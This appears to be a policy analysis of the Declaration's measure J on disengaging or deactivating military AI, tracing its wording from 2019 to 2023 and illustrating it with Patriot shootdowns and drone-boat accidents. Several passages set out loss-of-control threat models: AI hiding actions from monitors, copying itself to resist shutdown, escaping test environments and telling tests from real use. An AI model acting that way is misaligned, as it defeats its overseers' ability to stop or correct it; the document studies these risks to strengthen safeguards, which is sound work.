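# Deactivating military AI that behaves in unintended ways: the safeguard measure of the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy

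## The Declaration and the question of control

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (the Declaration) is a two-page international text on how armed forces should develop, deploy and use artificial intelligence (AI). The United States launched it in 2023 and invited other states to endorse it publicly. It has ten measures, lettered A to J, and is not legally binding. Measure J deals with systems that fail or behave in unintended ways, and gives switching such a system off as one example of a response. This makes it a candidate for an international norm against losing control of AI, that is, a standard of conduct that states expect of one another whether or not the law requires it. Its suitability as a norm depends on whom it applies to and what "losing control" means.

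American officials presented the first version on 16 February 2023 in The Hague, at a summit on responsible military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea organised. Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, spoke of "an obligation to create strong norms of responsible behavior", as Corder reported in *US launches artificial intelligence military use initiative*. The draft was slow to find public support. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note for the American Society of International Law from the end of October, counted twelve sets of best practices in it and reported no endorsing state. (The summit also produced a separate call to action, which 57 government representatives supported, China's among them. The two texts are easy to confuse.)

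A revised version with ten measures followed in November. On 1 November, the White House (2023), in *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives*, said that 31 states had joined the United States in endorsing it. Three weeks later, Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, reported 47 endorsing states. AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, dates the final text to 9 November and classes it as mainly for governments rather than the private sector.

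Most of the ten measures concern ordinary good management. States should have their armed forces adopt the principles (A), review whether a system's use will be lawful (B), put senior officials in charge of high-consequence applications (C) and reduce unintended bias (D). Personnel should take appropriate care (E), auditors inside the defence establishment should be able to examine a system's data and design (F), and users should be trained in its limits (G). Each system should have explicit, well-defined uses (H) and be rigorously tested across its whole life (I). Under measure J, states should have "appropriate safeguards" to reduce the risk of failures in "military AI capabilities". The measure gives two examples: being able to notice and avoid unintended consequences, and being able to respond when a system already in use shows unintended behavior, "for example by disengaging or deactivating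 deployed systems". The Declaration defines neither verb. In plain usage, disengaging a system means taking it off its current task while leaving it switched on, and deactivating it means switching off the system or one of its functions.

The phrase "military AI capabilities" covers more than weapons. According to *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023), a commentary by a Pentagon official who worked on the Declaration and a legal adviser to the US Army, it also includes software that helps commanders decide, systems that combine intelligence data, and even systems for payroll and recruitment.

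### What a state promises when it endorses

Unlike joining a treaty, endorsing the Declaration creates no duties under international law and gives other states no legal claim if the endorsing state fails to follow it. As Steene and Jenks stress, the Declaration neither changes a state's existing legal obligations nor adds to them. The law of armed conflict continues to bind every state, whether or not it has endorsed the Declaration.

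The Declaration is a political commitment that no court will enforce. Its measures use the word "should", but a list at the end of the text sets out what endorsing states "will" do: implement the measures, make their commitment public, release "appropriate information" about implementation, and keep talking with one another and with states outside the group. A government that does none of this may have to answer awkward questions from its allies or its own parliament.

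In return, the United States got speed and breadth. Talks on a possible treaty about autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, pick and attack targets without further human intervention) take place in Geneva, in a group of governmental experts that works by consensus. More than ten years after those talks began, states were still arguing over what counts as such a weapon, including whether the word "lethal" should be in the description, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. The Declaration covers all military AI and went from first draft to 47 endorsing states in about nine months. Endorsing states can also refine the measures or add new ones without parliamentary ratification.

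Campaigners for a treaty thought this was a poor compromise. An official of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, called the Declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and an attempt to undermine the effort to reach a treaty. Bruun and colleagues note that some contributors to a 2025 United Nations (UN) report made a milder complaint, that initiatives outside the UN, however useful, could fragment the field. The criticism is strongest for autonomous weapons, because many states were aiming for a binding instrument on them. It is weaker for other military AI, because the Geneva group has no mandate there and there were no treaty talks for the Declaration to displace.

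A political commitment holds only as long as governments are willing to keep it, which seems a more serious weakness in a safeguard that has to last. In December 2025 the United States voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, having voted for its predecessor a year earlier, and Bruun and colleagues attribute the shift partly to the change of administration. That vote did not affect the Declaration, but it illustrates how quickly a government can change its position when it has no legal duty to maintain it. Even the Declaration's supporters did not claim in 2023 that a norm already existed; Steene and Jenks describe the Declaration as a first step in a process that should lead to one.

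### Frontier models and agents

Much military software is narrow, meaning that it does one task, such as tracking incoming missiles. A single general-purpose AI system can write text, analyse images, produce computer code and operate a computer. Over 100 experts, with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, helped to prepare *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that uses "frontier AI" for particularly capable general-purpose AI. A frontier model, then, is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. The models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are familiar commercial examples. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which helps to explain why private companies rather than defence ministries build most of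 them.

Developers train such a model rather than writing its behavior line by line. An automatic procedure adjusts a very large number of internal values, called weights, each time the model makes a mistake, until its outputs fit the training objective. Developers cannot fully predict what the model will do in a new situation. So when a frontier model does something unintended, there is often no faulty instruction for an engineer to find and correct.

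A model that only answers questions can do limited damage by itself, but an AI agent can do more. Developers build an agent by giving a model tools, such as a web browser, a file system or other agents it can delegate to, and letting it work through many steps towards a goal with little or no human oversight. This is meant to save labour, but a person who does not check each step has fewer chances to intervene before a mistake causes harm.

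### What loss of control means

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". An enemy who steals a system and runs it controls it, so theft does not meet this definition. Neither does a case in which a system does something alarming but stops when the operator cuts the power, because the operator can easily regain control.

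Loss of control would require three conditions at once. The system would have to be capable of hiding what it does from monitors, carrying out long plans and surviving attempts to shut it down, perhaps by copying itself to other machines. It would also need a tendency to use these capabilities against its overseers. Finally, people would have to have placed it somewhere with enough access and permissions to do harm. An army that buys a finished model has little influence over the first two conditions but a great deal over the third.

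How likely this is remains disputed. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities, but their evidence stops in December 2025, before the 2026 incidents in which AI agents got out of their test environments. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies of behavior such as deception and self-replication and concluded that loss of control is "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. The systems studied date from mid-2025 at the latest, so the rating is of little use for judging today's models.

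The same paper also uses a looser definition, under which control is lost once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. By that standard, quite a lot of present-day AI is at least partly out of control. The paper also cites a scale from earlier research. "Deviation" does little harm and people can easily interrupt it; "bounded" loss of control does serious harm, but people can still interrupt it fairly easily; "strict" loss of control does serious harm and is hard to interrupt. Deactivation is useful in the first two cases and may keep them from growing into the third, where the off switch, more or less by definition, no longer works.

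Control is also distinct from alignment, which is the match between what a system pursues and what people want it to pursue. Uuk and colleagues point out that a misaligned system can remain under control if the safeguards around it are good enough. A state could therefore make progress on loss of control without solving the much harder problem of alignment.

Loss of control differs from malfunction, misuse and human error. Suppose an air base uses an agent to order spare parts. If the agent misreads a stock list and orders the wrong ones, that is a malfunction, because it has failed to work as its developer or user intended, and staff cancel the order. If a clerk tells it to ship parts to a private buyer, that is misuse, because the agent is doing what its user wants. If it flags a doubtful order and an officer approves it without reading it, the error is human. One cause of such errors is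 automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without enough scrutiny, and the training in measure G is partly a remedy for it. Loss of control would require the agent to copy itself to servers outside the base, open new accounts as staff closed the old ones, and keep ordering while nobody could find all the copies.

These categories overlap. Bengio and colleagues include loss of control in their chapter on malfunctions, as an extreme case. People could also bring it about by choice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which defines loss of control in nearly the same way, mentions deliberate decisions to release highly agentic systems. Loss of control can also happen passively, when organisations hand so many decisions to AI that effective oversight becomes impractical. This looks rather like automation bias across a whole institution.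 In each case, the distinguishing feature is that nobody can readily take control back.

Diplomats often use similar words for a different concern. When states at the UN worry about the "loss of human control", they mean mainly the use of force, and whether a person rather than a machine decides to attack. A weapon that selects and strikes a target without asking anyone may be working as its designers intended, and its crew may be able to switch it off at any moment. Such a weapon lacks human control in the diplomats' sense, although nobody has lost control of it in the safety report's sense. The spare-parts agent is the reverse case, since it uses no force. Both concerns came up in the same week of November 2023, when politicians, executives and researchers gathered in Britain to discuss the risks of AI. *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails* (2023) reports that the fear of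 algorithms turning on their makers was prominent there, while progress on guardrails for military AI came more quietly.

### Five questions for a loss-of-control norm

The word "control" appears in both debates, so a text can mention control or shutdown and still have little to do with the hazard in the safety report. Five questions help to sort such texts.

1. **Does it name the hazard?** A broad word can take in loss of control together with sensor faults and typing errors. That has some value, but governments that have agreed only on the broad word have not agreed to prepare for the rarer and graver case.

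2. **Does it require an ability to stop the system?** It matters whether this ability is a requirement or a suggestion. It also matters what kind of system the drafters had in mind, because a switch that works on a faulty drone may not work on software that resists shutdown or has copied itself elsewhere.

3. **Does it cover the systems and actors where the hazard arises?** Companies build frontier models, run them on their own or rented computers and sell access to armed forces among many other customers. Governments, meanwhile, tend to treat military and civilian AI in separate forums. The UN's new scientific panel on AI, for instance, has a mandate for non-military uses only, as Bruun and colleagues explain. A text for soldiers can miss the laboratory, and a text for laboratories can miss the army.

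4. **Does it apply before deployment as well as after?** An agent can already run code and use tools while its developer is testing it, and then only the barriers around the test keep it from the outside world. Testing has also become less reliable as a filter. Bengio and colleagues found that models more often distinguish a test from real use, so that a dangerous capability may go unnoticed until the system is in service.

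5. **Does anyone check compliance?** Legal force would not settle this, since a treaty can bind its parties without giving anyone the right to inspect them. Voluntary commitments can, for their part, include reporting or outside review. Without some form of checking, other states have only a government's word that its off switch exists and that somebody has tried it.

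## What measure J says and how its wording changed

Measure J is a single 43-word sentence. Whether it calls for an off switch depends largely on two phrases, "such as" and "for example". Neither appeared in the American texts it descends from, which from 2019 until the draft of February 2023 listed the ability to disengage or deactivate among the things a military AI system should have. The final text of November 2023 mentions disengaging or deactivating a system only as an example of what a safeguard might do.

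### The measure, phrase by phrase

States should "implement appropriate safeguards", wording that lets each government decide where to put them. A safeguard may be a component inside the machine, a second program that monitors the first, or a standing order on when the crew should stop. The purpose is to "mitigate" the risk of failures, a modest standard that a state can meet by making failures rarer or less harmful. Under measure D, states should similarly "minimize" unintended bias because, as Steene and Jenks explain, nobody could eliminate it completely.

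Measure J gives two examples of safeguards after "such as": the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and the ability to respond when a deployed system shows unintended behavior. It then introduces disengaging and deactivating with "for example", as possible ways of responding. Because deactivation is only an example of one kind of safeguard, a state could field a system with no off switch and still follow measure J, provided its other safeguards were appropriate to the risk. That would be hard to defend for a dangerous system, but critics would have to argue that the safeguards were not "appropriate", since the missing switch would not by itself breach the measure.

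In practice, detection and response depend on each other. An operator who does not notice that a system has gone wrong has no reason to stop it, and noticing is of little use without a way to respond. The measure lists the two abilities without connecting them, and does not specify whether a person or a machine should do the detecting.

The words "deployed systems" appear only in the part of measure J about responding to unintended behavior. The general recommendation covers failures in any military AI capability, and the ten measures apply to development as well as to deployment and use. Steene and Jenks also read measure J this way, and say its safeguards could operate at various stages, including design. So a fault that appears during a test falls under the general recommendation. The measure's one concrete response, disengaging or deactivating, concerns only deployed systems, and the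 Declaration does not define "deployed".

Measure J also does not define "unintended behavior" or specify whose intention counts. Suppose that engineers design a weapon to attack any vehicle with an active radar, but a commander believes that it attacks only air-defence vehicles. If it strikes a supply truck with an active radar, the engineers would call the strike intended and the commander would not. On a sensible reading, the strike counts as unintended if it surprises either the engineers or the commander, because measure J is about avoiding harm rather than assigning blame. Steene and Jenks add that lawful conduct may have unintended consequences. A state therefore does not need to find a violation of the law of armed conflict before it acts. Conversely, if a commander deliberately uses a system unlawfully and it works as he wished, the matter falls under measure B, on legal compliance.

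American officials have described the measure in terms that are stricter but narrower than the wording states endorsed. In a State Department summary that Steene and Jenks quote, high-consequence applications are to be "capable of being deactivated if they demonstrate unintended behavior". This makes the ability to be deactivated a requirement, but only for high-consequence applications.

### How much of a safeguard, and for which systems

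Only one of the two commentators, Steene, took part in developing the Declaration. The commentary is a good guide to what American drafters intended, but other endorsing states need not share its reading.

The measure applies to every kind of military AI, so they take "appropriate" safeguards to depend on what would happen if the system failed. On this reading, a state should use stringent safeguards where the consequences could be serious and lighter ones where they would be merely undesirable.

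Some such scale seems unavoidable in a measure that covers both payroll software and missiles, because a requirement strict enough for a missile would be far too strict for payroll. But each state places its own systems on the scale, and the commentary gives no thresholds. A government that wants a weapon quickly has an incentive to judge a failure unlikely or its consequences tolerable.

Their example is a system that uses AI to monitor a space-launch vehicle and destroys the vehicle if something goes wrong. A rocket that leaves its course can reach a populated area before a person on the ground has understood the data and pressed a button. The automatic system reacts much faster, so it provides a wider margin of safety than manual monitoring.

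In this example, the AI is the safeguard and stops a rocket, whereas measure J is mostly about AI that may itself need stopping. The example does show that, on this reading, a safeguard need not be operated by a human, and that an automatic one may be better where seconds matter. Engineers can measure a rocket's position and decide in advance how far off course is too far, but many AI systems lack such a convenient measure. It is much harder to write such a rule for software that summarises intelligence reports, where a wrong answer may look exactly like a right one.

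### Measures H and I as the baseline

Behavior can be called unintended only if someone has first recorded what was intended. Most of that record comes from measures H, on well-defined uses, and I, on testing. The tests under I should stay within the uses that a state has defined under H.

The three measures fit together roughly as follows. A defence ministry writes down what a system is for. Testers then find out how well it does that task, including how often it errs and in which conditions. Operators compare its behaviour in service with the written purpose and the test results, and a marked departure from either is a reason to use the safeguards in measure J. If the ministry never wrote down a clear purpose, the operators have nothing to compare that behaviour with. On design, Steene and Jenks write that the more loosely a state defines a system's use, the more likely the system is to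 produce functions or outcomes that nobody intended, and that a well-defined use makes rigorous testing easier.

A system's defined use is an imperfect baseline for judging whether its behavior is unintended. A system can behave in unintended ways within its defined use, as when software built to recognize tanks mistakes a tractor for one. Users can also deliberately take a system outside its defined use, in which case the problem is their decision. And the definition may be so broad that almost nothing the system does would fall outside it, especially for general-purpose models.

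Test results become outdated when a system keeps learning after it enters service. Measure I therefore has a separate sentence on such systems, under which states should check, for instance by monitoring, that learning has not weakened any "critical safety features". A deactivation function is an obvious candidate for such a feature. Although this sentence is in measure I and does not mention switches, it may be the Declaration's most useful provision for keeping an off switch in working order. Steene and Jenks would add safeguards for systems that learn in the field, in proportion to the harm a failure could cause.

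The Defense Innovation Board, an independent committee that advised the US Defense Department, had described these difficulties in 2019. In a document supporting its proposed principles, it warned that it can be extremely hard even to define the domain of use of some machine-learning systems, and that traditional testing is insufficient for those that learn continually. Systems made of several interacting AI components might have too many possible states for anyone to test them all. The Board therefore wanted engineers to make systems governable when they move outside their domain of use, and it wanted the systems to detect when this happens. Some would then refer back to a human operator for guidance, while others would halt.

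### The American and NATO principles, 2019 to 2021

The Board's work followed a dispute at Google over Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to identify suspected militants with AI. Some 4,000 employees had signed a petition against the company's part in the project, and Google announced that it would not renew the contract. *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* (Klare, 2019) recounts that Jim Mattis, then defence secretary, asked the Board in 2018 to recommend ethical principles. The military needed Silicon Valley's engineers and could not risk many more protests of this kind.

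The Board spent 15 months developing its principles. It held public listening sessions at two universities, consulted more than 100 experts and received almost 200 pages of public comments. It also tested the principles against realistic scenarios and current intelligence in a classified session. In October 2019 it published five principles, under which military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Measure J derives from "governable", and measures H and I derive from "reliable".

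The governable principle in the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* is that systems should be able to "detect and avoid unintended harm or disruption". Deployed systems should also allow for "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" if they show "unintended escalatory or other behavior". Escalatory behavior pushes a crisis towards a wider or more violent conflict.

The words "human or automated" were a late addition. According to Klare, an earlier version called only for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" such systems. Some members of the Board objected that this left too much to chance, and the Board added the phrase before it adopted the text. The change made it explicit that a human or an automated system must be able to carry out the shutdown, but an automatic switch alone would satisfy it. The Arms Control Association, a non-governmental organisation, had gone further,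 asking for human control over all weapons systems and automatic deactivation of any autonomous system that loses contact with its operators.

The concern about escalation came from how fast AI systems might react to one another. Two opposing systems could act faster than diplomats, leaving leaders too little time to find a way out of a crisis. In its supporting document, the Board compared this to a stock market, where exchanges automatically halt trading once prices reach a set threshold. For military systems, it suggested limiting the kind or amount of force a system may use, separating AI cyber systems from one another, and requiring several layers of authorisation. Such measures slow or contain a failure, and some would work even if nobody switched anything off.

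In a footnote to the same document, the Board explained why it did not require that every system be capable of complete shutdown. The Department already used weapons without AI that nobody could turn off or call back after a certain point, and the Board wrote that holding AI to a stricter standard could constrain the Department. It also conceded that worries about AI systems "learning and evolving to disobey commands are not unreasonable". It worded the principle with both considerations in mind.

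The footnote is the closest the drafting history comes to loss of control in the safety researchers' sense, in which a system has learned to disobey rather than merely broken down. The principle itself does not mention this concern. Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks 'off switch' to keep rogue AI in check* presented the proposal as a protection against such systems, but the headline overstated what the Board had recommended.

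The Board did consider the engineering problem behind disobedience. A system that learns by trial and error also learns from an operator's interruptions. If interruptions reduce its reward, it may learn to change its behavior in unwanted ways. The Board pointed to research suggesting that such agents can learn to perform their task well despite interruptions, a property called safe interruptibility, and recommended designing for it "where appropriate". That research, from 2016 and 2017, dealt with agents trained by reward and provides little evidence of how a modern language model with access to tools would react to an attempt to shut it down.

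The Defense Department adopted its own version in February 2020. Under the fifth principle in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, the Department "will design and engineer" its AI capabilities to notice and prevent "unintended consequences". It must also be possible to "disengage or deactivate" a system in use that shows unintended behavior. The Department replaced "should" with "will", which made the principle firmer, and "harm or disruption" with "consequences", which is wider. But it dropped the words "human or automated" and "escalatory".

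The Department had thus mostly returned to the version that some Board members thought inadequate. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, attributed most of the differences to lawyers who wanted language that suited the Department, and said the "spirit and intent" had survived. Navy Times (2020), in *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence*, reported this explanation and identified the governable principle as a change that might be contentious. Shanahan did not say why the lawyers objected to these particular words. He did make clear how he understood the result, and is quoted in PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* as saying that "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" a system that shows unintended behavior.

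The later wording first begins to appear in "governability", the fifth of six principles NATO adopted in 2021. Under this principle, AI applications will allow for "appropriate human-machine interaction" and make it possible to notice and avoid unintended consequences. If a system shows unintended behavior, it will also be possible to respond with steps "such as disengagement or deactivation". Disengagement and deactivation are already just examples here of the steps an ally could take. It might instead restrict what a system can do or hand its task to a person.

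Even so, NATO's principle is firmer than measure J because it says every application "will" allow for some steps in response, whatever those steps are. It also includes humans by referring to interaction between people and machines, which the American text of 2020 did not. NATO restated its six principles in a later strategy document, written after generative AI had come into wide use.

### The draft and the final text of 2023

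In February 2023 the State Department proposed the American wording to other governments. *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, an article in the trade publication Inside Unmanned Systems, reproduced all twelve measures. Under the one that became measure J, states "should design and engineer military AI capabilities so that they possess" two abilities, one for noticing and preventing unintended consequences and one for disengaging or deactivating deployed systems. This is nearly a copy of the 2020 principle, except that the subject changes from the Defense Department to states and "will" becomes "should". Two further sentences dealt with "other appropriate safeguards".

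Over the following months negotiators turned this into the single sentence of November.

| | February 2023 draft | November 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Main recommendation | "Design and engineer" systems that have both abilities, and add other safeguards | "Implement appropriate safeguards" |
| Detecting and avoiding unintended consequences | An ability that each system should possess | An example of a safeguard |
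| Disengaging or deactivating | An ability that each system should possess | An example of how to respond |
| Failures in view | "Serious failures", for the additional safeguards | "Failures" of any degree |
| Where safeguards may come from | Other military systems and non-military AI | Not mentioned |
| What triggers a response | "Unintended behavior" | "Unintended behavior" |

The main change is that the final text drops the draft's design requirement. Under the draft, a government buying a system could have asked its supplier where the deactivation function was, and engineers would have had to consider that function before building anything. The final text lets the government first decide which safeguards suit the risk, and it may conclude that a deactivation function is not one of them. Neither version was binding, so the change was from a firm recommendation to a looser one.

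The sentence about borrowing safeguards from elsewhere was also removed. This makes little practical difference, since states may still borrow them. But the draft's acknowledgment that makers of civilian AI might have useful methods for controlling it is gone, and measure J no longer mentions civilian AI.

The final wording has some advantages. Dropping "serious" extends the general recommendation to small failures, which matter if they are early signs of larger ones. The looser verb also covers safeguards that engineers cannot build into a product, such as a trained supervisor, a limit on where a unit may use the system, or a plan for carrying on without it. The draft's grammar placed the ability to deactivate in the AI capability itself, but if that capability is what has gone wrong, an outside switch under someone else's control may be more dependable. And "the ability to respond" allows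 measures short of shutting down, which may be the safest choice where a sudden stop is dangerous.

On balance, the text became more flexible and less demanding than the draft, which gives conscientious governments more room to act but also allows careless ones to do less.

Measure I changed in a similar way, but with a better outcome. In the February version, self-learning systems "should also be subject to a monitoring process" to protect their critical safety features. In the November version, states should ensure that those features have not degraded, for example by monitoring them. The method became optional, but the intended result is still explicit. In measure J, negotiators took out the requirement without stating an intended result in its place, which would have been something like "operators can always stop the system".

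Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, attributes most of the changes to the declaration to haggling over individual words, because the United States needed other governments to agree to specific language. Depp gives no particular reason for the changes to measure J, and Steene and Jenks explain the final wording but do not compare it with the draft. The new wording resembles NATO's principle and may have come from it, especially as measure D changed from the Pentagon's "deliberate steps" against bias to NATO's "proactive steps" in the same revision. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* had already described the February draft as an international version of the Pentagon's and NATO's texts. This evidence does not establish who proposed the new measure J, or why.

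#### The nuclear measure and other omissions

The draft also contained a measure calling on states to maintain "human control and involvement" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. In February, the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* treated this measure as a central proposal of the draft. Negotiators dropped it from the final Declaration.

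Depp explains that the commitment was dropped because many of the states that joined were reluctant to agree to constraints on nuclear weapons, which they thought would lend those weapons legitimacy. He expected little effect on American policy, since the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review already contained a similar commitment, and France and Britain had made the same promise in a joint statement with the United States. The loss mattered more for nuclear-armed states that had made no such promise. Similar language returned in September 2024 in the non-binding "Blueprint for Action" from a summit on military AI in Seoul, but China did not sign it, according to Fortune (2024).

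Measure J covers all military AI, so it still covers AI used in nuclear forces. On Steene and Jenks's scale, such systems would deserve the most stringent safeguards. But a safeguard that limits the damage when a system behaves in unintended ways does not require a human to make the decision in the first place. The draft had a separate rule requiring that, which the final text omits.

A smaller deletion also removed a reference to human judgment. In the February version, the personnel who develop and use military AI were to exercise appropriate care, "including appropriate levels of human judgment". The November version, measure E, mentions only appropriate care. The one explicit assurance of human authority over operations that remains is in the introduction, which says military use of AI should take place within "a responsible human chain of command and control".

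The number of measures fell from twelve to ten because the final text dropped the nuclear measure and moved the one on continued discussions to its closing list of commitments. Depp wrongly writes that negotiators abandoned the commitment to continue discussions. The final text did drop an instruction that those discussions consider how to apply the measures to exports of military AI.

### A payroll model and a loitering munition

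Two invented cases at opposite ends of the scale illustrate the measure. In the first, a defence ministry uses a machine-learning model to calculate the monthly pay of 80,000 soldiers. To follow measure H, the ministry writes down that the model is used to calculate pay from rank, length of service and allowances, for a clerk to approve. To follow measure I, staff run the model on two years of old records and compare the results with what soldiers were actually paid. The model updates itself every quarter, so after each update they also check that it still cannot change anyone's bank details.

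One month the model stops paying a housing allowance to soldiers who have recently moved base. This behavior is unintended because the written use includes allowances, even though the model has broken no law of armed conflict and nobody has tampered with it. A simple program detects that the total has fallen by more than two per cent and holds the payments. The clerk then disengages the model by paying everyone at last month's rate while engineers examine it. If they cannot find the fault, they deactivate the model and calculate pay by other means.

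These safeguards are light, and they are probably enough for a recoverable error, because the ministry can pay what it owes a few days late. But the level of protection depends on the consequences of failure, even for a payroll model. A failure that left most of an army unpaid for months in wartime would be serious, and the same model would then need a tested replacement on standby.

A loitering munition is a small flying weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. Suppose the defined use of one is to attack armoured vehicles inside a marked square for up to 40 minutes. Testers try it in poor weather and under radio jamming, and show it buses, tractors and burnt-out tanks as well as real targets, but in service it begins to follow a bus.

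The difference between "disengage" and "deactivate" matters if an operator is watching. The operator can disengage the munition by ordering it to leave the bus and resume circling, or deactivate it by disarming the warhead and bringing it down on empty ground. Just cutting the engine would be a poor safeguard, because the weapon would fall wherever it was with a live warhead.

Jamming may prevent either order from arriving. Engineers can prepare for this with automatic rules that disarm the munition when it loses contact, leaves the square or exceeds the 40-minute limit. Like a rocket's self-destruct system, these rules respond only to things that engineers can measure in advance. If the software mistook a bus for a tank inside the square, within the time limit and with the radio working, none of the rules would catch the error. Only the operator could, and he may have just a second or two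 once the final dive has begun.

The two versions of the measure lead to different conclusions about a cheaper munition with no abort function. Under the February draft, the munition falls short because its makers should have given it the ability to disengage or deactivate. Under the November text, its owner can reply that the munition relies on other safeguards: extensive tests, a short flight time, and orders to launch only where there are no civilians. Steene and Jenks's scale counts against that reply, because a failure would kill people and the safeguards should be correspondingly stringent. But the state that wants to use the weapon makes the judgment, and measure J does not disqualify a weapon for lacking an abort function. The United States has a separate policy for its own autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, so measure J is not its only rule on the matter.

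## Stopping a weapon: the Patriot shootdowns, drone boats and US Directive 3000.09

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires interceptor missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. A battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van, where a small crew watches a screen showing a symbol for each object the radar is following. The software classifies each object by its speed, height and path. In semi-automatic mode the crew orders every launch. In automatic mode the system fires at objects that meet its criteria unless the crew intervenes.

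During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The Patriot's software followed rules that engineers had written and did not learn from data, so it was much simpler than most of what people now call AI. But the system divided the work as measure J assumes, with a machine acting or recommending action and people ready to stop it.

### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

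In the early hours of 23 March, a British Tornado bomber was flying back to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery near the border was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, and the symbol on the screen showed the missile coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew fired, killing both men on board the Tornado.

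The British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They had tried to identify the aircraft with "identification friend or foe", a system in which a radio on the ground sends a coded question and a friendly aircraft answers automatically. No answer came, most likely because the Tornado's equipment had lost power without its crew knowing. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted version of the check. Its own communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through another battery's radio and lacked wider information about which aircraft were flying where.

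The board also criticised the classification criteria, which were broad because they were based on anti-radiation missiles worldwide rather than those Iraq was likely to have. The crew had followed their rules for self-defence. The board thought that if they had waited, the Tornado would probably have changed course and the software would have reclassified it.

This crew was able to stop the weapon. The Tornado would have survived if they had done nothing, and a minute was long enough to decide on that. They fired because everything they could see was consistent with the software's mistake. An operator can detect unintended behavior only with some information that does not come from the faulty part of the system. Here both independent sources, the coded reply and the wider air picture, were missing.

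The amount of friendly traffic made such mistakes likely, and the crews had trained to trust the software. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while nine ballistic missiles had threatened the areas that Patriots defended. If, for illustration, the software had misread one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile, there would have been about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles, so nearly a third of all alarms would have been false.

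John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on the Patriot during its development, later studied the shootdowns. In *Patriot Wars* (2017) he argued that designers had automated whatever they could without thinking enough about what work this left for the crew. Operators had little to do for most of a shift, then had to judge in a minute or less whether the machine was wrong. Testers had found misclassified tracks many years before the war, but neither the software nor the training had dealt with the problem properly.

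### The Hornet, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado was shot down, other pilots had reason to fear the Patriot batteries too. On 24 March, an American F-16 pilot's instruments warned him that a radar had locked on to him. He fired a missile at the radar and destroyed part of a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt.

Commanders could not switch the Patriots off while Iraq was still firing ballistic missiles. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), they instead had crews keep the launchers on standby, so that a battery could not fire until someone made its launchers ready. In this report's working terms for measure J, this disengaged the weapon without deactivating it, because the radar and software kept running.

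On 2 April the software classified a track near Karbala as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered launchers made ready, intending to prepare for an engagement. But the engagement software was still in automatic mode, so the system fired without a further command as soon as the launchers were ready. It hit a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. US Central Command's investigation concluded that the system had mistaken the Hornet for a missile. Scharre adds that the track was probably false, caused by interference between Patriot radars working close together.

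The precaution failed because two separate settings determined whether the system would fire. Standby stopped the launchers from firing, while the choice of automatic or semi-automatic mode determined whether the system or a person made the decision. Commanders had put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode, so the order to get ready was unintentionally an order to fire. That order would also come at the worst time, because crews would ready their launchers only when a missile appeared on the screen, and a false track would look like a missile. In semi-automatic mode, a person would still have made the final decision once the launchers were ready, though with only seconds to make it.

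The Defense Science Board task force recommended giving operators more oversight and control, and changing the software, displays and training to support this. More human control would not have been enough by itself, because people in a hurry can believe a wrong display or misread a correct one. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado decided for themselves to fire. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser with a different air-defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computers correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, but some of the crew reported that it was descending towards them.

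### Drone boats off California, 2025

The same kinds of problem appeared in newer machines when the US Navy tested unmanned boats off California in July 2025. Reuters reported that August that one boat had stalled and, while officials were trying to fix the software fault, a second ran into its side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. The two boats came from rival makers, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies.

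A few weeks earlier, another BlackSea craft suddenly accelerated while under tow and capsized the support boat towing it. Rescuers pulled the support boat's captain from the water. According to Reuters, both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and the separate autonomy software that steered them.

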